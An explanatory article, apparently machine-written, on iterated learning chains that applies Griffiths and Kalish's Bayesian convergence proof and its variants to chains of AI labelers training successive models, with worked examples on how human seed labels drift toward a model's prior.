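# Iterated learning chains and the drift of transmitted judgments toward learners' priors

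## Chains of learners, and why AI labelers can form one

Iterated learning is learning from the behavior of someone who learned it in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and songs and stereotypes spread the same way. AI models can also form such a chain. Suppose a company asks people to mark ten thousand chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, then trains a model on the marks. That model marks new replies to train a second model, which does the same for a third, and so on, with no further labeling by people. The tenth model learns the original readers' idea of an unacceptable reply only through the nine models before it.

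Such a sequence is a transmission chain, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. One step is a generation, in which a learner takes in data, forms a view and produces data for the next learner. The readers' marks are the seed labels. Even careful learners can shift the labels, because no finite batch of examples fully determines a rule. Ten thousand marked replies don't determine how to treat a reply unlike any of them, so the learner has to rely on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

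### A learner with two rules to choose from

Probability theory can quantify an inductive bias. Each candidate labeling rule is a hypothesis. Suppose there are only two, a strict rule and a lenient rule, which disagree only about replies that give a drug dose. The strict rule labels these replies unacceptable, and the lenient rule labels them acceptable.

The prior is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing the chain's data; let it be 95% for the lenient rule and 5% for the strict one. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis were true. Say that labelers slip one time in ten, so that a follower of the strict rule marks a dose reply unacceptable with probability 0.9, and a follower of the lenient rule does so with probability 0.1. The posterior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis after combining the two by Bayes' rule:

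P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, d is the data, and P(d) is the sum of the numerator over all hypotheses, which makes the posteriors add up to one.

Now the learner sees one dose reply marked unacceptable. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for the strict rule and 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for the lenient rule, so the posterior for the strict rule is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%. The learner still thinks the lenient rule is more likely, even though the label favors the strict one. After a second such label, the products are 0.0405 and 0.0095, and the posterior for the strict rule rises to 81%.

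The calculation adapts a two-language example from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, by the cognitive scientists Griffiths and Kalish (2007). They suggest reading the prior more as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis than as a belief. Here that amount is two labels. As in their example, some data favor neither hypothesis. A label on a reply that both rules treat alike, such as bomb-making instructions, leaves the posterior unchanged. Ten thousand labels, none of them on replies about doses, would therefore teach the next model nothing about doses, and its prior would determine how it judged those replies.

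After computing a posterior, a learner still has to choose a hypothesis. A sampling learner picks each hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability, so after one label it would adopt the strict rule about 32% of the time. A maximizing learner picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, so after the same label it would always adopt the lenient rule.

### From Bartlett's stories to Bayesian learners

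The experimental method is older than the theory. In 1932 the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which one person studied a picture or a story and reproduced it from memory, and the next person did the same with that reproduction. He called the method serial reproduction. In the chapter that introduces it, reprinted as *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), he argued that many people in succession shape the final form of a rumor or a decorative design in a group, and he built the chains to study the combined effect of their changes. *Iterated Learning* (Smith, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, traces the modern work back to these chains.

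Later psychologists often credited Bartlett with the view that memory always distorts. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that he did not hold so sweeping a view. His evidence at most suggests where a chain ends up. *How memory biases affect information transmission*, a formal analysis from 2008, describes his materials as relatively uncontrolled. With a folk tale, it is also hard to measure a reader's biases separately from the changes the reader makes to the tale.

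In the late 1990s, linguists arrived at the same design through computer simulation. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, reviews this work, much of it his own. Simulated agents learned to pair signals (usually strings of letters) with meanings by observing a sample of another agent's pairings, then produced pairings for others to learn from. The first agents got random pairings, but over the generations the languages became compositional, so that the meaning of a whole expression followed from the meanings of its parts. Compositionality is what lets people understand "cyan pentagon" without having met the phrase before. Kirby attributes the change to a bottleneck, the limited sample each agent saw. An arbitrary pairing survives only if the next learner happens to see it, but a learner can rebuild a regular pattern from a few examples. Up to a point,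 structure appeared faster when agents saw less data.

The programmers could have built the structure into the learning algorithms without noticing. The simulations used neural networks, grammar-finding programs and other learners, and it was hard to tell what biases each one had. Griffiths and Kalish (2005), in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, addressed this problem by using Bayesian learners, whose biases the modeler must write down as a prior. They proved that, under certain conditions, a chain of sampling learners converges to that prior whatever data it started from.

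In the 2007 paper, a prior already covers everything that affects how easily a learner arrives at a hypothesis, including memory limits and experience from other domains. The learner doesn't have to be biological, so a language model trained on a large part of the internet before it is given its first label also has a prior.

### How one model's judgments train another

A language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then shape its behavior with judgments about good and bad output. An AI labeler is a model that supplies these judgments, as preferences, safety labels or scores, to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how human judgments enter a model's training, and an AI labeler can replace the person at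 each point.

The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. A labeler can write the responses or choose them from candidates.

Preference training starts from comparisons instead, since it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. From many comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

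P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, typically the one produced by the imitation stage. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting so far that it can exploit flaws in the reward model. It also lets the starting model influence the outcome independently of the labels. Another method, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

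*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how a model can do the comparing. The team at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered provocative prompts, then critiqued and revised its answers using written principles, and the team fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate the revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produced two responses to each prompt. A separate labeler, usually a model that had only been pretrained, then received the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle began "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

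The team took the probabilities the labeler gave to "A" and "B" as the next token, rescaled them to add up to one, and used them as the label, so a 70–30 split went into training as 70–30. These soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. When the labeler reasoned in writing first, it nearly always put almost all the probability on one answer, so the team limited its probabilities to the range from 40% to 60%. Without that step, the trained models gave more extreme responses. The team trained one preference model (their name for a reward model) on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and used it to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

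The labeler need not be a different or better model than the one in training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports improvement on text-generation tasks even when the labeler was the exact version of the model that training started from. It also reports that having the labeler score each response directly during training worked better than using a reward model.

Developers have since joined several of these single links together. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled preferences. Smaller models from the Qwen3 family learned to judge from those labels, and these judges then trained another model. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains a judge of answers about images in rounds, using the judgments from one round as training data for the next round's judge. A selection step between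 rounds filters these judgments. The designers built pairs in which they already had grounds to think one answer better, and kept a judgment only if the judge picked that answer in both orders of presentation.

*J-Zero* (2026) goes further by having one system set tasks, solve them, judge the solutions, and retrain the judge on labels produced within this loop. To check the labels, its developers showed the judge's training pairs to an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. For one of the two kinds of pair, the outside model agreed with the loop's label more than 60% of the time at every round, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the agreement rate is not far above chance and the outside model is also an AI, this is only modest evidence that people would have agreed with the labels.

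Commercial models can also learn from earlier models. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its model Claude writes and ranks responses in line with a "constitution", the company's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, and that this material can be used to train future versions of Claude. The constitution adds human input from outside the chain, so the chain is not sealed like the one in the opening example. But the constitution is not fully independent of the chain, because Anthropic asked earlier Claude models to comment on the text.

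### What corresponds to what

The parts of the theory line up with the parts of a labeling pipeline as follows.

| Term | Chain of language learners | Chain of AI labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A language | A labeling rule |
| Data | Utterances | Items with the previous model's labels |
| Prior | What the learner expects before hearing anyone | What the model would say without those labels |
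| Likelihood | How probable the utterances are in a given language | How probable the labels are under a given rule |
| Posterior | Probability of each language after listening | Probability of each rule after training |
| Generation | One learner listens, then speaks | One model trains, then labels |

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues worked out a correspondence of this kind for language models in general. In their version, the hypothesis is whatever connects inputs to outputs. It may be as vague as a standard of helpfulness, and often nobody can write it down. They attribute the prior to the text a model trained on and the task instructions in its prompt. Their theory concerns models that pass on examples, and they grant that it fits methods in which one model evaluates another's work less directly, though an evaluation can count as part of the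 data. The theory needs little change to cover labelers, with the reply as the input and the label as the output.

If instructions count as part of the prior, the chain in Constitutional AI began at the prior on questions of harm. Its labeler had never trained on human harm labels, so its judgments of harm came from pretraining and the prompt, which included a few worked examples. The chain therefore had no human seed labels on harm to lose. Forgetting is a concern where people supplied labels that differ from what the model would have said anyway.

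The model each generation starts from also matters. In a reinitialized chain, every generation trains from the same starting model, while in a continual chain, each generation continues training from the previous generation's weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used reinitialized chains because they give every learner the same prior, as the Bayesian theory requires, whereas the prior can change in a continual chain. Even for reinitialized chains, Guo, Wu and Yiu claim only a structural correspondence with the theory, not a formal equivalence, and how far that correspondence holds for working labelers is an empirical question.

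Suppose the human readers marked 90 in 100 of the replies about drug doses unacceptable, while the starting model, given the instructions but no labels, would have marked 30. If the rate is still near 90 after ten generations, the chain has kept the content of the seed labels. If it has fallen to about 30, the chain has returned to the prior. A rate of 5 or 99 would be amplification, an outcome more extreme than the prior or the starting trait. A rate of 60 would be ambiguous without figures from later generations, because the chain could still be falling or could have settled on a compromise. If the readers and the starting model had both marked 30 at the outset, keeping the content of the seed labels and returning to the prior would produce the same rate.

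## The proof that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to their prior

Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 model is a transmission chain with one learner in each generation. The first data set can come from any source, and in a labeling chain it is the seed labels.

The model assumes that all the learners have the same prior and know how the data arise, meaning that the likelihood P(d | h) they use in Bayes' rule is the true probability that a labeler following rule h would produce the labels d, slips included. It also assumes that they are sampling learners, which adopt each hypothesis with its posterior probability. The theorem is that, as the chain gets longer, the probability that its latest learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the seed labels were. Chains of maximizing learners generally do not converge to the prior.

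### Markov chains

A learner's hypothesis depends on the past only through the previous learner's data, and those data depend only on the previous learner's hypothesis. Someone who knows which rule the ninth learner held can't predict the tenth learner's rule any better by finding out about the first eight. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. Its transition matrix lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Here the states are hypotheses, and the probability that a learner adopts hypothesis i when its predecessor held hypothesis j is

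q(i | j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j)

Σ_d is the sum over every data set d that the predecessor might produce. P(d | j) is the chance that it produces d, and P(i | d) is the chance that the learner adopts i after seeing d.

A distribution is stationary if another generation leaves it unchanged. Imagine a thousand separate chains, 600 of them on the lenient rule and 400 on the strict one. Some chains switch rules in the next generation, but if about as many switch each way, the totals stay at about 600 and 400. A chain is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and doesn't cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm. By a standard theorem, an ergodic chain has exactly one stationary distribution and approaches it from every starting point. So to prove that an ergodic chain converges to the prior, it is enough to show that the prior is stationary.

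### The proof, line by line

Suppose the previous learner's hypothesis follows the prior, so that it is j with probability P(j). To find the probability that the next learner adopts i, take the transition probability from each j and weight it by P(j):

Σ_j Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j) × P(j)

The factor P(i | d) doesn't involve j, so it can move outside the sum over j:

Σ_d P(i | d) × [Σ_j P(d | j) × P(j)]

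The bracket is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, which is the P(d) at the bottom of Bayes' rule:

Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d)

Because the learner samples from its posterior, Bayes' rule supplies P(i | d):

Σ_d [P(d | i) × P(i) / P(d)] × P(d)

The two P(d) terms cancel, and P(i) comes out of the sum:

P(i) × Σ_d P(d | i)

The probabilities of all possible data sets under any rule i add up to one, so only P(i) remains. The next learner therefore adopts i with its prior probability, which makes the prior stationary.

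The cancellation requires learners to share a prior, use the correct likelihood, and sample from the posterior. The first two assumptions are needed for the P(d) that the learner divides by to equal the real frequency of d, and sampling is needed for the learner to choose each hypothesis with the probability given by Bayes' rule. In his encyclopedia entry, Smith accordingly limits an exact match with the prior to "some restricted cases".

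The proof holds whatever the hypotheses are about and however much data each learner sees. Kirby had credited the emergence of structure to the bottleneck, but in the theorem the size of each learner's sample affects how fast the chain converges, not the distribution it converges to. Griffiths and Kalish illustrated this in their 2005 paper by simulating chains of learners that chose among 260 miniature languages, of which four were compositional and 256 assigned signals to meanings arbitrarily. When the compositional languages shared half of the prior probability, the languages appeared in proportion to their priors over 10,000 generations, whether each learner saw one, three or ten examples. When the compositional languages shared only 1% of the prior, compositionality did not emerge.

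An outside observer usually sees a model's labels and not the rule behind them. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the labels also converge, to what a learner would produce if it drew a rule from its prior and labeled by that rule. This also holds for a learner that averages the predictions of all rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one.

### Why the starting point fades

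The seed labels enter the chain only through the first learner, and Griffiths and Kalish describe what that learner saw as "ultimately only a single piece of information". Every learner, however, applies the prior, and does so as if its data did not already reflect the prior's influence on every earlier learner.

Each learner reasons correctly from the assumption that its predecessor's rule was drawn from the prior. If that assumption is true, the learner's posterior gives the correct probability of each rule. When human readers start the chain, the assumption is false for the first learner, but it comes closer to being true for later learners as the readers' influence fades.

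Griffiths and Kalish also reached the result through Gibbs sampling, an algorithm for drawing two linked quantities when their joint distribution is hard to sample directly but each is easy to draw given the other. A Gibbs sampler draws the first quantity given the current value of the second, then the second given the new value of the first, and in the long run the pairs follow the joint distribution. A chain of sampling learners does the same with data and hypotheses. Learning draws a hypothesis given the data, and labeling draws data given the hypothesis. The joint distribution is P(d | h) × P(h), so the hypotheses on their own follow the prior, P(h).

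Because of this equivalence, what statisticians know about Gibbs samplers applies to chains of learners. The distance from the prior shrinks by a roughly constant factor each generation. Statisticians want to remove the influence of the starting state, and Diaconis, Khare and Saloff-Coste (2008) explain in *Gibbs Sampling, Exponential Families and Orthogonal Polynomials* that one way to deal with it is to throw away the first part of the run. But a company that passes its readers' judgments down a chain of models wants to keep that influence.

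### Two labeling rules, worked through

The earlier example of lenient and strict rules for replies about drug doses can be worked through with the numbers that Griffiths and Kalish used for two languages. The prior is 0.6 for the lenient rule and 0.4 for the strict one. The overlap s, the share of replies that both rules treat alike, is 0.5. Labelers make errors 5% of the time, and each learner sees one labeled reply.

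Suppose the first labeler follows the strict rule. The next learner can then be in one of three situations:

| What the next learner sees | Probability | Posterior for the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that both rules treat alike | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| A dose reply marked unacceptable | 0.475 | 0.03 / 0.41, or about 0.07 |
| A dose reply marked acceptable by a slip | 0.025 | 0.57 / 0.59, or about 0.97 |

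Multiplying across each row and adding the products gives 0.30 + 0.035 + 0.024, so the learner switches to the lenient rule with probability 0.36. Most of that probability comes from the first row, where the learner falls back on its prior. The same calculation for a labeler who follows the lenient rule gives a 0.24 probability of switching to the strict one.

How fast a Markov chain converges depends on the second eigenvalue of its transition matrix. For two states, that eigenvalue is one minus the sum of the switching probabilities, which here is 1 − 0.36 − 0.24, or about 0.40. After each generation, this fraction of the gap between the current distribution and the stationary one remains. A chain that starts on the strict rule has a gap of 0.60, because the probability of the lenient rule is 0 instead of 0.6. The gap shrinks to 0.24, then 0.10, then 0.04, so the probability of the lenient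 rule is about 0.36 after one learner, 0.50 after two and 0.56 after three.

The chain keeps switching between the two rules, spending 60% of its generations on the lenient rule and 40% on the strict one. Averaged over many such chains, late labelers would mark 41% of dose replies unacceptable, compared with 95% for the first labelers.

### When the chain keeps its start

The theorem fails if the chain isn't ergodic. In the two-rule example, this happens when the rules disagree about every reply (s = 0) and labelers never make mistakes. Any label then identifies the rule with certainty, so every learner adopts its predecessor's rule and the second eigenvalue is 1. Each rule is a sink, a state the chain never leaves, so the chain keeps the rule it started with.

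Any overlap or noise restores ergodicity, but convergence may still be slow. With no overlap and a slip rate of one in a thousand, Griffiths and Kalish's formula gives a second eigenvalue of 0.996, so the gap takes 166 generations to halve. Giving each learner more labels also slows the chain. With the original overlap and noise but ten labels per learner instead of one, the gap takes about 43 generations to halve. With a hundred labels, it takes more than a trillion. The theorem still guarantees convergence to the prior, but nobody will ever run a chain that long.

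The 2005 simulations showed the same thing on a smaller scale. When each learner saw ten examples, some compositional languages lasted for hundreds of generations, even though the totals over 10,000 generations matched the prior.

A learner cannot adopt a rule to which its prior assigns zero probability, however many labels support it. If the human readers' rule has zero prior probability, the chain loses it in the first generation.

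### How long a numerical judgment lasts

When a chain chooses between two sharply different rules, it either keeps the seed rule or abandons it in one jump, and having many labels makes that jump very unlikely. Many judgments can also change by small amounts, and these drift much sooner. For example, a labeler might mark 90% of dose replies unacceptable, or 89%, and a learner can't reliably distinguish these rates even with a thousand labels.

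Let the hypothesis be a rate, the probability that a labeler marks a dose reply unacceptable. Suppose the prior is worth k labels. This means that the learner starts out as if it had already seen k labels, with a fraction μ of them marked unacceptable. (Formally, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters kμ and k(1 − μ).) The learner then sees n real labels, of which a fraction x say unacceptable. The mean of its posterior pools the real and the imaginary labels:

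(n × x + k × μ) / (n + k) = μ + w × (x − μ), where w = n / (n + k)

The learner samples a rate from this posterior and labels n new replies at that rate. Both steps add randomness, but neither changes the average. The expected deviation from the prior mean is therefore multiplied by w in each generation, and after t generations it is w^t times its initial value. Its half-life is ln 2 / ln(1 + k/n) generations, which is close to 0.69 × n/k when n is much larger than k.

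For example, let the readers mark 90% of dose replies unacceptable, while the prior mean is 30% and the prior is worth a single label:

| Labels per generation (n) | Share kept per generation (w) | Half-life in generations | Expected rate after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | about 7 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.990 | about 70 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | about 690 | 89% |

Only the ratio of n to k matters. If the prior is worth a thousand labels and each generation also gets a thousand, the deviation halves in every generation. The theorem doesn't specify how many labels a language model's pretraining is worth on a given question, so somebody has to measure it. Only labels that bear on the question count toward n, so a batch of ten thousand labels with ten on drug doses has n = 10 for doses. The same chain could therefore keep the readers' judgments about common kinds of reply for hundreds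 of generations and lose their judgments about rare kinds within a few.

The formula carries over from yes-or-no labels to scores on a continuous scale. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) models people who reproduce a quantity from memory, such as the width of a fish, and pass the result on. If the prior and the noise are both bell-shaped, each reproduction keeps a share 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance) of the deviation from the prior mean. Averaging n scores divides the noise variance by n, so the share becomes n / (n + k), where k is the noise variance of a single score divided by the prior variance. The chain therefore returns to the prior faster when scores are noisier and more slowly when the prior is wider.

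For yes-or-no labels, Diaconis and colleagues proved that w = n / (n + k) is the second eigenvalue of the whole chain, so it governs how quickly the full distribution of outcomes, as well as its average, comes to match the prior. For a fixed prior and a chain that starts from unanimous labels, convergence takes a number of generations proportional to n. In their worked case, each generation has 100 labels, all 100 of the first labels agree, and the prior treats all rates as equally likely, which makes it worth two labels. They measured the distance from the stationary distribution by the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. This distance is still above 0.18 after 50 steps and below 0.02 after 200. Guo and colleagues likewise expected the 50,000 passages per generation in their chains to slow the amplification of biases without eliminating it.

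A single chain also fluctuates around this average. *Model 16*, a programming tutorial on cultural evolution, includes a simulated run with ten observations per learner and the same flat prior. The run started from 5 out of 10, and the next ten learners produced 8, 9, 5, 7, 3, 2, 7, 2, 5 and 0.

With more labels, the rate varies less at random, but this variation can still hide the drift toward the prior. In the last row of the table above, the rate is expected to fall by only 0.6 percentage points over ten generations, while random sampling alone would typically move it by about 4 points in either direction. A single chain that moved from 90% to 86% would therefore be poor evidence of a return to the prior. Detecting such a slow drift would require many parallel chains or some other way of averaging out the noise.

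### Judgments with many parts

A real labeling policy covers many questions. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009), in *Convergence Bounds for Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*, worked out how the time to convergence grows with the number of questions. They wanted to know whether human languages resemble each other because of how people learn or because of a common ancestor. If a chain's starting language soon stops influencing later ones, shared ancestry becomes a weaker explanation.

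In one version of the model, a language is a list of N yes-or-no settings, such as whether a sentence may leave out its subject. Each learner's data leave m randomly chosen settings open, and the learner fills these in from its prior, which gives all languages equal probability. Convergence then takes on the order of (N/m) × log N generations.

The reasoning resembles working out how many cereal boxes one must buy to collect every coupon in a set. Once a setting has been open, its new value doesn't depend on the first learner, so the chain no longer depends on its starting point once every setting has been open at least once. New settings open quickly at first, but the last few take a long time. With N settings and one open per generation, the expected wait is N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) generations.

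For a labeling policy with 50 yes-or-no points, the wait is about 225 generations if each batch of labels leaves one point open, or roughly 45 if it leaves five open. Fifty such points allow about a quadrillion different policies, so the influence of the starting policy fades after the chain has visited at most a tiny fraction of them. If a point is left open only once in ten generations on average (m = 0.1), the wait grows to about 2,250 generations.

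Rafferty and colleagues obtained the same bound for learners who infer a ranking of N constraints from data sets that each fix the relative order of all but m. Written principles with an order of priority have this form. In simulations with a prior that favored one prototype, chains converged faster the more strongly the prior concentrated on it.

They applied the first version to human history. At 25 years per generation, anatomically modern humans have had about 4,000 generations in roughly 100,000 years. Linguists' estimates of the number of settings ranged from about 20 to 100, and convergence was plausible for a variety of values of m. But they hesitated to draw strong conclusions, partly because each learner in the model had only one teacher, which leaves no chance to correct errors in transmission. In a longer treatment, *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of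 a common ancestor* (2014), convergence generally took longer as the model became more realistic.

Labeled data would probably also break the model's assumption that every setting has the same risk of staying open, because a batch of labels is likely to leave the same rare questions open in generation after generation. The readers' answers to those questions would disappear early, while their answers to common questions could last longer than any chain a developer would run.

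## What the theory predicts when its assumptions are relaxed

The convergence proof assumes that learners sample from the posterior, share a prior and know how their data are generated. It also assumes that every batch of labels is the same size and that nothing enters the chain from outside. AI labelers could violate any of these assumptions. Some violations exaggerate the prior, and others remove its influence. A steady supply of human labels keeps the chain somewhere between the prior and people's own judgments.

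### Learners that pick the most probable rule

In the two-rule example, suppose the prior is 0.6 for the lenient rule and 0.4 for the strict one, half of all replies are about doses, labelers make mistakes 5% of the time, and each learner sees one label. A maximizing learner then adopts the strict rule only if it sees a dose reply marked unacceptable, because no other label raises the strict rule's posterior above one half.

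A labeler on the strict rule produces some other label with probability 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525, and its successor switches to the lenient rule. A labeler on the lenient rule marks a dose reply unacceptable only by a slip, so the opposite switch has probability 0.025. Switches in the two directions balance when the lenient rule's share is 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.025), or about 0.95. Late labelers would then mark 9% of dose replies unacceptable, compared with 41% in a chain of sampling learners. The exaggeration also develops quickly, because the gap from the long-run share shrinks to 45% of its previous size with each generation.

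The exact strength of the prior plays no part in this calculation. It matters only which rule the prior favors, and whether one label can overturn it:

| Prior for the lenient rule | Long-run share if learners sample | Long-run share if learners maximize |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 5% |
| 51% | 51% | 95% |
| 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 96% | 96% | 100% |

Two starting models at 49% and 51% would therefore end up with nearly opposite policies, even though nobody could tell them apart by their first answers.

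Griffiths and Kalish matched chains of sampling learners to Gibbs sampling, and chains of maximizing learners to stochastic EM, a variant of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. Statisticians use EM when some of their data is missing, for example when they know where some points lie but not which cluster each point belongs to. EM calculates how probable each way of filling in the missing data is under the current hypothesis, chooses the hypothesis that best fits the completed data, and repeats. Stochastic EM instead fills in the missing data with a single random draw.

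A maximizing chain works like stochastic EM, a statistical method that fills in missing data by sampling from the current hypothesis and then re-estimates the hypothesis. In the chain, one labeler draws labels d from its rule, and the next learner picks the rule h with the highest P(d | h) × P(h). A statistician also has some real observations, so stochastic EM tends to stay near the hypothesis that the prior and those observations jointly favor. The chain has only sampled labels, so it tends to stay near the peak of the prior, and it strays further when hypotheses change more readily between generations.

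This is only a rough guide. If the two rules disagree about every reply, a maximizing learner switches rules only after a slip. Slips are equally likely in either direction, so each rule holds half the time, whether the prior for the lenient rule is 51% or 90%. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, likewise argue that it is easy to find settings where the prior has no influence on maximizing learners. With the original overlap, giving each learner ten labels instead of one also lowers the lenient rule's long-run share, from 95% to about 85%.

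In 2007, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths used maximizing learners to argue that cultural transmission can turn a weak bias into a strong regularity. In their model, a language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes. For example, the meanings might be verbs and the classes might be ways of forming the past tense. Learners prefer regular languages, which treat all the verbs alike. The prior makes a fully regular language 24 times as probable as one that treats every verb differently when the bias is strong, and 1.16 times as probable when it is weak.

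With sampling learners, the long-run languages would differ as much as the two priors. Kirby explains in *Simulating Language 8* that with maximizing learners, the strength of the regularity depended on the amount of data, not on the strength of the bias. Learners who saw three examples exaggerated the preference more than learners who saw ten. Kirby concludes that a strong universal in the world's languages need not come from a strong innate constraint, but only if learners pick the best hypothesis. In a chain of labelers who choose this way, a slight leaning in the starting model could become a nearly uniform policy.

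### Learners that copy frequencies

A learner can also use no prior and reproduce the proportions in its data. If 90% of the dose replies it sees are marked unacceptable, it marks new ones unacceptable 90% of the time. In the earlier formula, this corresponds to a prior worth zero labels.

Let x be the share of N labels that are "unacceptable", and x′ the share in the next generation. Each new label is "unacceptable" with probability x, so x′ has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/N. The average over many chains therefore stays constant. But x changes at random within a single chain, and if it reaches 0 or 1 it stays there, because a learner that has seen only one kind of label will produce only that kind.

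Every chain eventually reaches 0 or 1. Since the average across chains must stay at its starting value x₀, the share of chains that end at 1 is x₀. If the human readers marked 90% of dose replies unacceptable, nine chains in ten would eventually reject every dose reply and one in ten would accept them all.

Disagreement within a batch shrinks at a fixed average rate. The probability that two randomly drawn replies get different labels is 2x(1 − x). The average of x′² is its variance plus the square of its mean, so

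average of x′(1 − x′) = x − x² − x(1 − x)/N = (1 − 1/N) × x(1 − x)

With N labels, each generation removes an average of 1/N of the remaining diversity. Diversity halves in about 7 generations with ten labels, 69 with a hundred and 693 with a thousand.

Biologists call this process genetic drift, or neutral evolution. *Neutral Evolution* (Blythe, 2011) shows that many different accounts of how speakers store and copy words lead to the same equation, under which every variant but one dies out. Blythe proposes drift as a null model for language change, which researchers should rule out before attributing a change to anything else. He also describes a model by Reali and Griffiths in which learners do have a prior and adopt the mean of their posterior. The prior then works like genetic mutation and keeps bringing back variants that drift would eliminate, so several can coexist indefinitely.

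Under a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the chain's behavior depends heavily on the type of learner. A maximizing learner chooses the most probable rate, which under this prior is exactly the observed one, so it copies what it observes and its chain ends at 0 or 1. A sampling learner's chain visits all rates equally often.

A researcher could easily mistake the result of copying for a prior. Suppose many chains of copiers start with half their items labeled unacceptable. Half of the chains end with no items labeled unacceptable, and half end with all of them labeled that way. A researcher who assumed that the learners were sampling from their posteriors would infer a prior that favors all-or-nothing labeling. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, call this a "false prior" and propose rerunning the chains from different starting points. Chains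 of sampling learners reach the same distribution every time, while chains of copiers end with all items labeled unacceptable more often when more items start with that label.

The test requires chains long enough that the starting point no longer affects the results for sampling learners, which could take hundreds of generations with large batches. It also can't distinguish sampling from every kind of maximizing, because the maximizing chain in the two-rule example also stops depending on its starting point. Experiments would have to determine which kind of learner a given language model resembles.

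### Learners that misjudge their data

Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When extremists win*, simulated a jury whose members misjudge how much one another's votes reveal. The jurors take a straw poll by passing around a notepad, and each can read the previous juror's vote in the indentations on the page. Every juror has heard the same evidence and gives the plaintiff a 60% chance of being right, but each treats the previous vote as independent evidence that is correct 90% of the time. The probability of a vote for the plaintiff rises along the chain to about 67%.

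Navarro and colleagues attribute the rise to double counting, since the previous juror's vote rests on evidence that the current juror has already used. In terms of the proof, the jurors use the wrong likelihood, because they assume a 10% error rate in the votes when every juror in the simulation records exactly the verdict they reached. If one vote in ten were an error, the jurors' beliefs would settle at 60%, and if two in ten were, they would settle at about 57%. A labeler therefore overshoots the prior if it assumes too much noise in its labels, and falls short if it assumes too little.

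Learners can also be wrong about how many sources their data have. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated a very large population in which each learner's examples could come from different teachers. The learners were sampling learners, but each still had to settle on a single language. With a 60% prior for one of two languages, 5% noise and equal numbers of speakers at the start, the favored language's final share depended on how many examples each learner saw:

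| Examples per learner, each from a randomly chosen teacher | Final share of the favored language |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 5 | nearly 100% |

When all of a learner's examples came from one teacher, the share stayed at 60% however many there were.

The exaggeration comes from how a Bayesian learner treats a split sample. Suppose a model gets three labels for dose replies from three different labelers, two saying "acceptable" and one saying "unacceptable". If it assumes that one labeler produced all three, either the single "unacceptable" label or both "acceptable" labels must be slips. With a 5% slip rate, one slip is 19 times as likely as two. The model therefore treats a two-to-one majority as 19-to-1 evidence, and the majority grows as later learners do the same.

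A majority language can grow even when the prior favors the other one. With three examples per learner, the less favored language won whenever it started with more than about 55% of the population, and by Smith's equations it would then keep about 97%. Pooling labels from several models could therefore preserve the seed rule against the prior if most of the first models had learned it, but would eliminate the rule if most had not.

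This result concerns learners who mistakenly assume that all their examples come from a single language. Ferdinand and Zuidema point out that their learners could not consider a mixture of several languages as a hypothesis. Smith suggests that learners who know their examples may come from different people might still converge to the prior.

### Learners with different priors

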